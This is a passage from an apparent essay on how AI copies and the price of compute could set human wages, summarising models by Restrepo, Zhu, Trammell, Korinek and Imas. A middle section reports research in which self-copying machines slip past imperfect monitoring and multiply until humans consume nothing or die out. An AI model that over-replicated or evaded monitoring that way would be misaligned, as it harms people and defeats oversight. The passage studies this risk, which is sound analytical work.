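Governments could limit the number of copies, or require operators to pay for each one. Suppose a law allows 300 copies on the plot of land where 100 people work. All 400 workers then earn $2.50 an hour, compared with $2 under free copying. A copy costs $2 an hour to run, so permission to run one is worth 50 cents an hour, and an operator who runs one illegally gains the same amount. If the running cost falls to $1, the gain from running an illegal copy rises to $1.50.

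Hanson expects evasion for this reason. He told Gizmodo that minimum wages for emulations would put the places that adopted them at a competitive disadvantage, and that businesses would use hidden copies unless enforcement was draconian. For today's agents, this probably overstates the difficulty of enforcement within one country. A file of weights is easy to hide, but copies earn nothing until they run, and running them at scale takes data centers with thousands of racks, which are hard to hide. Competition between countries is harder to overcome, since the country with the loosest limit gets the extra output.

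Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists other responses: paying every person a subsistence income, reserving certain property for humans, and steering technological progress. The subsistence income would have to exclude copies, because paying them would fund the population growth that makes the income necessary. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if each new mind receives resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short.

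### Whose subsistence

Competition from copies pushes human pay toward the cost of running a copy, which may be above or below what a person needs to live. If a person needs $3 an hour and an equally capable copy costs $4 to run, the person can undercut the copy, and competition from copies alone cannot push wages below $4. If the copy costs $2, wages can fall below what the person needs while copies still cover their running costs. The word "subsistence" can obscure this difference, because for a copy it means only that the owner breaks even.

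People can also live on income other than wages. Hanson and Caplan, who disagree about much else in the book on emulations, agreed in conversation that future humans could consume far more than they need to survive while much more numerous machines earned only subsistence wages. Hanson argues that the wealth of people who own land and machines would grow about as fast as the economy, so even a small holding could support someone comfortably. This would not help people who own nothing. Korinek's argument in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* ends with superintelligent entities commanding a growing share of scarce resources and pushing most people below subsistence. The same fall in wages is consistent with either outcome, depending on who owns the scarce inputs and whether that ownership lasts.

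### When copies make copies

In all of these models, investors decide how many copies to run. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) instead examines an economy in which each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into making more machines. Hardware and a fixed supply of electricity produce output, which can become consumer goods or new hardware. Each machine makes a set number of copies of itself, including its program, then turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. An efficient machine makes one copy, enough to replace itself. People decide how much electricity each machine receives and can unplug it, but they cannot rewrite its program.

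Now suppose an error creates a few machines that make 1.01 copies each. If buyers can read the programs, they refuse to pay for the offspring of these machines. Firms that run the machines lose money and stop supplying them with electricity, so the line dies out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the new line receives as much electricity as any other and grows by 1% each generation. Efficient production is then unstable, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only machines and humans consume nothing.

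Ely and Szentes prove that this remains the only stable outcome when buyers can monitor machines almost perfectly. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made to within 0.1, with larger errors steadily rarer up to that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies will give a reading that an efficient machine could not produce only about 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all of its offspring in those cases, its line grows by about 0.5% each generation (1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005). More accurate monitoring would catch this machine, but one that deviated less would still spread.

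The proof concerns stability, not how quickly consumption would collapse. In this example, a deviant line can grow by at most 0.5% per generation, so it would need about 2,800 generations to grow a millionfold. If monitoring were ten times as accurate, the advantage would be a hundred times smaller. Imperfect monitoring could therefore protect people for a long time, particularly if they used that time to replace the software.

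Developers today choose which AI systems to copy when they decide which weights to load onto new chips. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this selection resembles the breeding of domestic animals. Buyers think ahead and can choose docile systems, so even ruthless competition need not favor selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

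*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies cases between those two situations. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all, and people help to restore them. A line of copies that uses some of its resources to help people grows more slowly in normal times, but if people preferentially restore the copies that helped them, that line recovers better from failures and can outgrow its rivals. With the paper's illustrative values, people must identify helpful copies correctly about 86% of the time before selection favors any help.

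An increase in the number of copies can undo this arrangement. When each restoration takes human effort, more copies mean less help for each, and it is no longer worthwhile for copies to help people if they can partly restore themselves. If they can also multiply faster than the human population without human help, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero. Copies that depend on humans to recover cannot cause this outcome, because a shrinking human population would leave them unable to survive the next failure.

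## The case that wages follow the price of compute

The Malthusian argument depends on an input that stays scarce while copies multiply. In an economy that needs only people and compute, wages settle at the value of the compute that could do the same work, which need not be as low as subsistence. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives this result for a whole economy, and Zhu derives a similar one for a single task. Both conclude that human work keeps some value but the price of compute limits wages.

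### Two ways to do any piece of work

In Restrepo's model, output depends on many kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers once somebody has found out how. If people spend L hours on a task, Q units of compute go to the same task, and c units of compute replace one hour of human work, then

work done = L + Q/c.

People and compute are therefore perfect substitutes within any one task, but the tasks may depend on one another in almost any way. A task that nobody knows how to automate has an infinite c. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale and no inputs other than human skills and compute.

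The results rest on two premises. The first, which is how Restrepo defines AGI, is that c eventually becomes finite for every task and settles at a level above zero. Every task can then be automated, but doing so is not always worthwhile. Physical work fits the definition because Restrepo counts the energy and machinery that computers control as part of compute. For work that seems to need a human touch, he argues that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so c is high but still finite. For example, few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine.

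The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without bound. Restrepo notes that the world's computing capacity rose from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and about 10^21 recently, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. A limit of 10^54 would still mean that growth is bounded, but the results only require compute to become large enough.

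### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo classifies work by what happens when its quantity stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Bottleneck work must expand or become infinitely valuable for output to grow without limit. His suggested examples are energy production, food, logistics, science and national defense. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity and bounded in price while output grows without limit. It might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

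The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a conference where participants wanted Restrepo to change the term because it suggests a step in some present-day process that still needs a person. Benzell proposes that a task is a bottleneck when its elasticity of substitution with other work is one or less. Restrepo's definition is wider. With a constant elasticity of 3, the economy could grow forever without more of the task, but the task would still count as a bottleneck because the value of an extra hour of it would also rise forever. Work is supplementary only if the value of an extra hour can stay below some ceiling.

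AI eventually takes on every bottleneck task. Suppose only people do one of these tasks. Their hours are limited, so the value of an extra hour keeps rising as the economy grows, while the value of compute in its other uses does not. Eventually the hour is worth more than the c units of compute that could replace it, and a firm gains by switching to compute. People may still work alongside the machines, but comparative advantage can't keep a bottleneck task exclusively human forever.

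### How output becomes a sum

Suppose that all work is a bottleneck, and that compute has become plentiful enough to do some of every task. An hour of human work then saves c units of compute, which the economy can use elsewhere. People can therefore be counted in units of compute, and a task that receives Q units and L hours has Q + cL units in effect. Adding these up over all tasks gives one pool:

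pool = total compute + the sum of c × L over all tasks.

The only remaining decision is how to divide the pool among tasks. With constant returns to scale, a pool twice as large allows twice as much of every task and so twice the output. Output must then equal the pool multiplied by some constant, A. People add most to the pool by doing whichever of their possible tasks has the highest c. Restrepo calls this highest value the compute-equivalent units, or CEU, of their skill. The result is

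output = A × (total compute + the sum of CEU × number of workers over all skills).

Compute and labor now add to output separately, regardless of how tasks were combined before. An extra unit of compute raises output by A, so compute rents for A. An extra worker raises output by A × CEU, which is the wage.

In a simple example, an economy has 100 people and two tasks, drafting and checking, and anyone can do either. Hourly output is worth $20 × √(hours of drafting × hours of checking). One unit of compute replaces an hour of drafting, but replacing an hour of checking takes four units.

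| Units of compute | Who does the work | Output per hour | Wage | Price of a unit of compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do both tasks | $1,000 | $10 | – | 100% |
| 100 | Compute drafts, people check | $2,000 | $10 | $10 | 50% |
| 400 | Compute drafts, people check | $4,000 | $20 | $5 | 50% |
| 1,600 | Compute drafts, both check | $10,000 | $20 | $5 | 20% |
| 39,600 | Compute drafts, both check | $200,000 | $20 | $5 | 1% |

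Once there are 400 units of compute, output is $5 × (compute + 400), since each of the 100 people counts as four units. The wage stays at $20, the price of four units of compute. Adding more compute doesn't lower its price, because compute can do both tasks and production needs no third input that could run short.

In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, or faster in a version where compute is also used to do science. Wages stay where they are, so the labor share approaches zero. Restrepo illustrates how far it could fall by valuing people at the computing power of their brains, which he puts at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second each. Eight billion people would total 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 operations per second, a negligible fraction of 10^54. By the same figures, present computing capacity would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match the human total.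 But brain-based estimates like these reveal little about timing.

The cost of the compute needed to replace a worker also caps wages in supplementary work. Suppose replacing an hour of a tour guide's work takes ten units of compute, which cost $50, but visitors already have enough guides and value another hour at only $12. Nobody automates the job, and a guide who can do nothing else earns $12. If the guide's pay rose above $50, automation would become worthwhile. Supplementary work can therefore offer stable jobs, but not wages that keep up with economic growth.

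### The no-AGI zone

The model also implies that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy without AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining that a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone where they use only the old methods. Because returns to scale are constant, one percent of the workforce would produce one percent of the old output there. The old economy had no compute to pay for, so all of that output was wages. The rest of the economy would lose the group's marginal product, which equals its current pay. If current pay were lower than the old wages, moving the group would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so current pay must be at least as high as the old wages.

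In the example, ten people who left could assign five to drafting and five to checking and produce $100 an hour, so no employer can hire them for less than $10 an hour each. This holds even if nobody leaves, as long as they could.

The proof applies to total wages, not to every worker's wage. A person whose skill was scarce under the old methods may lose a great deal while others gain. Restrepo's July 2025 draft, *We Won't be Missed*, proves the result only for the long-run limit. The October version extends it to every date along the way.

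*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) gives an earlier result for economies that also use ordinary capital. With constant returns and competition, wages are whatever remains of output after firms have paid for capital and materials. If technology raises output and the cost of capital goods does not rise relative to consumer goods, the remainder grows and so does the average wage. But the result compares economies only after capital has fully adjusted, so it does not address Barnett's concern that copies may multiply faster than the roads and factories they use. It also assumes a constant interest rate. Very profitable investment in compute could raise interest rates, and the paper shows that wages can then fall.

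The no-AGI zone fails if people and AI compete for another scarce input. In the earlier example of a plot of land, 100 people produced $1,000 an hour and the landowner took half. Ten of them could have rented a tenth of the plot for $50, produced $100 and kept $5 each. Once copies can be run for $2 an hour, the same tenth rents for $125, which is more than the ten people can produce on it. They can no longer afford to leave, and their wage falls to $2.

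Restrepo acknowledges this exception and adds that even then, the sum of wages and returns to land cannot fall. On the plot, it rises from $1,000 to $1,450, but $1,250 of that is rent, which goes to the landowner, and only $200 is wages. Benzell and Fradkin object that a powerful AI economy might use up what the people in the zone need, and that investors might stop paying for equipment that makes people productive. Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which limits how far wages could fall. The Malthusian forecast also depends on whether AGI would expand that supply fast enough.

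### Gradual and sudden transitions

How workers fare during the transition depends on whether compute or knowledge is the limiting factor. Restrepo considers two extreme cases and assumes in both that all work is a bottleneck and that more compute in some tasks raises the value of labor in others.

In the first case, developers know how to automate tasks before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. The table above shows this case. As compute grows from 0 to 100 units, people move from drafting to checking. Compute then does all the drafting, and the growing supply of drafts makes checkers more valuable, so the wage rises from $10 to $20. At 400 units, the four units of compute that replace a checker cost as much as the checker earns, so firms start to automate checking and the wage stays at $20.

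An economy with more skills would adjust less evenly. Restrepo finds that a group's pay can decline for a while as its members leave an automated task, then recover until firms automate the group's next task. Firms automate each group's tasks in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least. Total wages rise throughout, and nobody's pay drops suddenly.

In the second case, compute is plentiful, but further automation requires better algorithms. Suppose the economy has 1,600 units of compute but nobody knows how to automate checking. Checkers are very scarce relative to drafts and earn $40 an hour, while compute rents for $2.50 a unit. When a developer finds a way to automate checking, the wage immediately falls to $20 and the price of compute doubles to $5. Output rises from $8,000 to $10,000 an hour. Owners of compute receive all of that gain, plus the $2,000 that workers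 lose.

In this second case, automating a group's last task always lowers its pay, because its members have no other task to move to. Before that, they may earn a large premium only because developers have not yet automated what they do. Actual transitions could combine both cases. In the conference slides *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo suggests that a few very valuable uses of compute, such as scientific research, might keep it scarce everywhere else, which would make the change more gradual.

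The drop from $40 to $20 also illustrates an objection from Thompson and colleagues, who discussed the paper at the conference. The no-AGI proof compares wages with those in an economy without compute, but workers today would be more interested in a comparison with the present economy, which is already partly automated. A checker whose wage falls from $40 to $20 still earns more than the $10 paid without compute, but has lost half their income. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's October version keeps the comparison with zero compute, though its account of sudden transitions allows for the losses they describe. The proof therefore gives little assurance to anyone whose wage already benefits from computers.

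### A ceiling on the wage for one task

Zhu's version of the argument needs only three numbers. Let λ be the number of agent units that match one worker, k the compute that each agent unit uses, and r the rental price of compute. Replacing an hour of the worker's time then costs λ × k × r. A firm that had to pay the worker more than this would use agents instead, so anyone still employed on the task earns at most

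W ≤ λkr.

If people and agents both do the task, the wage equals the cost of having agents do the same work. If agents cost more than people, firms don't use them, and the wage depends on the labor market as before.

If one agent matches one worker (λ = 1) and uses one hour of an Nvidia H100 chip for each hour of work (k = 1), and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the wage ceiling is $2 an hour. This is an illustration at 2024–2025 prices, not an estimate for any real occupation. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a price of $2.74 for October 2026, which would raise the ceiling to $2.74. Zhu's other cases include a ceiling of 10 cents an hour, if a small model can do the work with a twentieth of the compute at the $2 price, and a ceiling of $10, if a person is worth two agents and the chip rents for $5 an hour.

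Few people in rich countries could accept $2 an hour, so many would leave the task. The ceiling does not apply to their next job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three stages for workers whom AI can replace. Before firms adopt AI, these workers are cheaper than the AI input. During the transition, their wage equals the price of that input. Once AI is cheaper, they all leave their old work to help produce AI, and they earn their marginal product in that job.

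Zhu's formula agrees with Restrepo's model, in which c corresponds to λk and A to r. But the formula covers a single task, and a person can often choose among several. In the example, when compute is plentiful, the ceiling is $5 for drafting and $20 for checking, so people check and earn $20. Zhu similarly distinguishes a junior paralegal, who might spend 80% of the time on work that agents can replace, from a senior litigator, who might spend 30%. The litigator's remaining work, such as strategy and managing clients, may become more valuable as agents get cheaper. Zhu also notes that employers may pay extra for accountability or trust, which the formula leaves out.

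### Why cheap copies need not make labor cheap

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to do the same work, which lowers k. Zhu calculates that if this continues at a steady rate and r stays constant, the ceiling approaches zero. But r depends on supply and demand. Once the chips are busy, anyone who wants to run another copy must outbid the current users, and they will bid more if a copy can earn more.

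The two-task economy shows how much this matters. The next table assumes plentiful compute and changes only how much of it each task needs.

| Compute to replace an hour of drafting | Compute to replace an hour of checking | Price of a unit of compute | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $5 | $20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $10 | $20 |
| 0.25 | 4 | $10 | $40 |
| 1 | 1 | $10 | $10 |

In the second row, algorithms have become twice as efficient at everything. Each unit of compute does twice as much, so its price doubles and the wage does not change. In the third row, AI has improved only at drafting. People still do the checking, compute is worth more, and the wage doubles. In the last row, AI has improved only at checking, where people used to have their greatest advantage. The wage falls to $10, the lowest possible in the no-AGI zone. Wages in this economy therefore fall because people lose their advantage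 at their best task, not because copies get cheaper in general.

The price of compute can also fall, and the effect on workers depends on why. In the perfect-substitutes case of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, an eightfold increase in the total amount of work halves both the wage and the rental price of AI if other capital stays fixed and earns a third of income. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, compute gets cheaper because more of it is available, and total wages rise. In the first table, the price of compute falls from $10 to $5 while the wage doubles, because people have moved to the task where they save more compute.

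Among the policies Zhu discusses, a tax on compute would raise the ceiling on pay for tasks that agents can do, and cheaper electricity for data centers would lower it. We can't infer the effect on overall wages from either change, because cheaper compute can raise the value of other work.

Song shows that even a fixed stock of chips earns a lasting rent only while users need all of its capacity. If chips sit idle, their owners compete for customers, which lowers the price until the rent disappears. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes such a surplus, at least a temporary one.

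### Doubts about the two premises

Restrepo's ceiling on wages holds only if compute can do every bottleneck task, so a single bottleneck that it can't do can overturn the result. If checking could never be automated in the example, the wage would keep rising past $20 with the square root of compute, reaching $199 an hour at 39,600 units, and the labor share would stay at 50%.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think checking is the exception. Like Restrepo and Zhu, they expect pay for work that firms can easily measure to fall toward the cost of compute. But they argue that the scarce input will be people's capacity to verify what agents have done and to take responsibility for it. They think using AI to check AI can create false confidence because both may have the same blind spots. Restrepo's first premise implies that some finite amount of compute can check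 as well as a person, which rules out this exception in the long run. Catalini and colleagues' argument is more persuasive for the period before compute can do so.

Thompson and colleagues give sports as another possible exception, because compute can't replace an athlete if spectators value human struggle and achievement. They do not think this seriously damages the model, since AI doesn't have to do every task, only enough of them for output to grow without limit. Responding to the same example in the slides, Restrepo argues that human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even an art form everyone valued without limit would support rising wages for only a select few. His argument implies that few people would benefit, but not that their share of income would be small.

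A further objection is that Restrepo's model assumes constant returns to scale in a production function that covers both how work produces goods and how much satisfaction people get from them. The assumption may be reasonable for factories, but Thompson and colleagues point out that people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. People may also have enough of some goods, or want others mainly because their neighbors don't have them. If richer consumers shift their spending toward work that people do, labor's share could decline more slowly than the model implies. Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would still earn their marginal product if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

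They object to the second premise because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Someone has to pay for the chips, and progress in making them has slowed. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Better algorithms have helped more. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. These gains must also end eventually, and further growth in compute would then cost proportionally more.

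Growth in compute could therefore stop before the economy reaches Restrepo's limit. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Investors will stop adding chips if too few uses repay the cost of additional ones. In the two-task economy, if compute stopped growing at 100 units, people would do all the checking and receive half of total income, but their wage would be no higher than before.

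## The case that human work stays well paid

In Restrepo's model, people keep earning wages because any compute that does their work has to come from some other use. Several writers think people could earn much more than they do in this model, even if AI were better at every task. Some also point to the scarcity of compute, while others argue that machines will never fully replace people, or that customers will want a person to do certain work.

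### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in the work for which it gives up the least, even if others do that work better. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because typing takes time away from deals. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that AI is in the venture capitalist's position, because the amount of compute is finite at any moment and human brains don't use any of it.

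Suppose an hour of AI work can produce either $1,000 worth of research or 20 letters, and a person can write 2 letters an hour. A letter written by AI then costs $50 in lost research, so a firm gains by hiring the person at any wage below $100 an hour. Now suppose compute becomes so abundant that another hour of AI research is worth only $10. A letter written by AI then costs 50 cents, so the firm would pay the person at most $1 an hour.

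Comparative advantage is the same in both cases. If the person could do a thousandth as much research as the AI, each letter the person wrote would cost 50 cents in lost research in the first case and half a cent in the second. Both amounts are a hundredth of what is lost when the AI writes a letter. Comparative advantage therefore explains who should write the letters, but not how much the writer earns. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point by noting that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although everyone has a comparative advantage in something.

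In reply to readers who expect compute to become very cheap, Smith argues that more AI makes society richer, and the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of diverting AI to lesser tasks therefore keeps rising. That could happen, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute falls as compute becomes plentiful, then levels off. In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell, Korinek's coauthor, described Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months. People found many new uses for computers, but not fast enough to keep the price up. Patel suggested that AI may be changing this, since better models make the same chip more valuable.

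When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that its claim is only that well-paid work is possible, provided that something limits AI without also limiting people. Energy and land would not qualify, because people need them too. Smith expects compute to have its own limits and cites Rock's law, the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak evidence, because newer factories also produce far more computing power, and the cost of a computation has fallen for decades.

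In another of Smith's examples, the AI does better work rather than faster work. An appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 to a patient and one with a human doctor $200, but the same compute could do $2,000 worth of engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient. If the price of that compute fell to $900, the AI appointment would leave the patient $100 better off, and the human doctor could charge no more than $100. Below $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the human doctor worked for free. A lower fee may not make up for a worse diagnosis in the way that a lower hourly rate can make up for slow writing.

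Restrepo questions whether people and AI would specialize at all. In David Ricardo's example of two countries trading two goods, at least one country specializes, but the other may not. A very large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. AI would be the large country, so if letters were bottleneck work, AI would eventually write some of them too. The person would then earn exactly what the AI gives up to write the same letters, $100 or $1 an hour in the example. Small countries gain from such trade because they sell at the large country's prices, but their gains stop growing once the large country makes both goods.

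### Close but imperfect substitutes

Wages could keep rising with output if people always contributed something that machines could not fully replace. Trammell and Korinek show that this happens, even if people's own productivity never improves, when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above one but finite. Wages then grow with output raised to the power 1/elasticity. The following table shows an economy with 100 people, an elasticity of 2 and an hourly output of $10 × (√machines + √people)².

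| Machines | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labor share | Machines that add as much as one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | $121,000 | $110 | 9% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,201,000 | $1,010 | 1% | 100 |

The wage rises fiftyfold while the labor share falls from 50% to 1%. Wages rise much less if machines are closer substitutes for workers. With an elasticity of substitution of 20, a hundredfold increase in output would raise wages by only 26%, and scarce land could cancel that gain.

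The last column shows where this result departs from Restrepo's. In this economy, the number of machines needed to match one more worker rises without limit. Restrepo assumes that some fixed amount of compute can always replace an hour of any work, so wages eventually stop rising. For wages to keep rising, people must contribute something that no fixed amount of compute can match, and differences in relative skill are not enough to meet that condition.

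Wages and the labor share may also move in opposite directions in the near term. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. It estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise average wages. It also warns that pay could fall in some sectors. Economists dispute the size of the earlier decline. In the conversation with Patel, the economist Alex Imas mentioned research that finds no decline when the accounting is consistent.

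Average pay can also rise while some workers lose a lot. Trammell and Korinek extend their comparison with immigration to immigrants whose skills differ from natives'. Total pay for natives must then rise, because the two groups gain from trade, but natives in the jobs that immigrants do best may earn less. The effects of full automation could be much more uneven. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell 2025) describes an economy in which machines complement one type of worker and replace another. If people can't move between the two types of work, automation might lower almost everyone's wages while raising those of a few.

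### Capital drawn away from workers

These results treat all capital as alike, but a truck or a workshop makes people more productive, while a robot can work without them. Trammell thinks that economists in particular tend to overlook this difference and conclude that more productive capital can't lower wages.

The first section's example had 100 workers and 100 machines, which together produced $10 × √(workers × machines) an hour. Each worker and each machine earned $5 an hour. Suppose the owners can convert any machine into a robot that works alone. They will keep converting machines until a machine used by workers earns as much as a robot.

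| Hourly output of a robot | Machines that workers use | Wage per hour | Total output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 or less | 100 | $5.00 | $1,000 |
| $10 | 25 | $2.50 | $1,250 |
| $20 | 6.25 | $1.25 | $2,125 |

Saving more doesn't help the workers. If the owners had 10,000 machines and each robot produced $10 an hour, they would still leave only 25 machines with the workers, because a 26th would bring in more money as a robot. In this example, wages can rise again only if people's productivity grows faster than the robots'.

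*Wages under superintelligence* considers the extreme case, in which AI gets more out of every unit of capital than people do at every task. AI can then outbid people for all capital, and people earn only what they can produce with their bare hands. One reader objected that people could form separate communities, as the Amish do. Those communities would have the same weakness as Restrepo's no-AGI zone if their members had to rent their land and equipment.

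People who own capital can gain even when wages fall. Suppose each of the 100 workers owns one machine. Before the robots, each earned $5 an hour in wages and $5 in rent. With robots that produce $10 an hour, each earns $2.50 in wages and $10 in rent, so their total income rises from $10 to $12.50. A worker without a machine goes from $5 to $2.50.

The effect of more capital may also depend on how far automation has gone. In the baseline simulation of *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads, much as in Korinek and Suh's model. Once automation is complete, adding AI and physical capital raises wages again. But if intelligence and physical capital complement each other, the wage gains from adding AI gradually run out.

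### Work that people value because a person does it

No amount of compute can replace a person if customers care that a person does the work. Korinek suggests that this may remain true of childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls such work the relational sector and adds teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of its tasks. For example, a doctor's job would belong to it if AI made the diagnosis but patients paid more to hear it from a person.

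Imas expects people to spend more of their money on human service if AI makes most goods cheap. A similar shift happened when food became cheap. People could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on other things, and the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. Imas cites an estimate that higher incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest. Spending should therefore move again toward whatever people want more of as they get richer, and rich households already favor human service. The top fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth in 2022, but the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

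Imas also has experimental evidence that people value things more when others can't have them, which might make this demand hard to satisfy even as everyone gets richer. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a randomly chosen group wouldn't be able to buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but only 21% to that of a print made by AI. Imas and Mandel conclude that buyers see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce.

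The prints are weak evidence about nursing or teaching, where exclusivity matters less. Imas also points out that relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans, but many of these people do work that no machine can yet do, so the figure doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person if they had a choice. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to measure this, which would compare what people would pay for the same service with and without a person doing each task.

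Live entertainment sales show real demand, though on a small scale. According to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026), a record 159 million people attended Live Nation events in 2025, and the company's revenue passed $25 billion. That revenue is less than a tenth of one percent of US GDP, even though it includes sales outside the United States, where most of the audience was.

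The economist Daniel Susskind discusses several reasons for preferring a person to a machine and asks how long each would last. People still enjoy watching human chess players, decades after a computer beat the world champion, because they value human achievement. A dying patient may want the company of someone who can feel what they are going through. Some people think it is wrong to let a machine sentence a defendant. But few patients would insist on a human doctor if AI became much better, and audiences may develop a taste for art made by machines. Moral objections will last only if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they make fewer mistakes will have no reason to object once machines make fewer than humans do.

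### Whether new goods win out

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell first explains how even a mild preference for human services could keep the labor share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. If L stays at 1 while K grows from 2 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 12% to 52% to 99%. The share rises because extra machine-made goods add so little satisfaction that their price falls faster than their quantity grows.

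Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to approach zero, mainly because machines can make new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of income. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today. Many people still like it, but they now have many other drinks to choose from.

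Imas replies that craft workers lost out to factories when most households could afford only the cheaper product, and that richer households may choose differently. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet the share of income spent on performers is still close to zero, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. Trammell concludes that what the rich buy today doesn't show what everyone will buy once they are as rich, because there will be new things to buy. Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, but that new technology has lowered labor's share of income anyway.

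Performers are only a small part of the relational sector, so their low share of income is weak evidence about care or teaching. Care and teaching have kept a large share of spending, but mostly without competition from machines that could do the whole job. Neither the performers' income share nor the spending on care and teaching shows what customers would choose if they had such machines. In the conversation with Patel, Imas agreed that the labor share could go to zero if new machine-made goods arrive fast enough and human services don't become more varied at a similar rate.

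People have limited time, so demand for human services could fall even if they were free. A concert takes up an evening, and people may turn down a free ticket if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough. Forethought's essay uses this example to explain how wages, not only the labor share, could fall to zero.

Saving by the rich could also shift income away from workers. Some rich people prefer building up companies to buying services, and those who never lose interest in accumulating wealth will end up with more and more of it. If robots can build everything these people invest in, little of their money will reach workers. Imas responds that wealthy industrialists have usually ended up spending their fortunes, often to win admiration, though Patel suspects this is partly because they die.

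Human services could shrink to a tiny share of a much larger economy and still pay well. Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, even though engines have replaced them for most work. Conversely, the labor share could stay high while typical wages fell far behind the rest of the economy if most labor income went to a few stars, as Restrepo suggests could happen in the arts.

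## What a copy costs to run and who sets its price

Unless customers insist on a person, the pay for human work depends partly on what an agent would cost for the same work. Zhu puts the ceiling on the wage for a task at λ × k × r, where λ is the number of agent units that match one worker, k is the compute per agent unit, and r is the rental price of compute. From late 2026 figures, r can be estimated much more precisely than λ or k. Firms pay the price a seller sets for agent work, which can be well above the seller's cost.

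### An hour of agent work in late 2026

In October, an Nvidia H100, the chip in Zhu's examples, rented for $2.74 an hour, according to an index of actual transactions. The median of 36 advertised rates was higher, at $3.53, EconoTimes reported. Zhu assumes that an agent using a leading model needs half an hour to two hours of H100 time to do an hour of a senior professional's work, while a small specialized model needs three minutes for simpler tasks. The table shows the wage ceiling if one agent unit matches one worker.

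| H100 rent per hour | Small model (0.05 chip-hours) | Leading model (0.5) | Leading model (1) | Leading model (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (Zhu's figure) | $0.10 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| $2.74 (transactions) | $0.14 | $1.37 | $2.74 | $5.48 |
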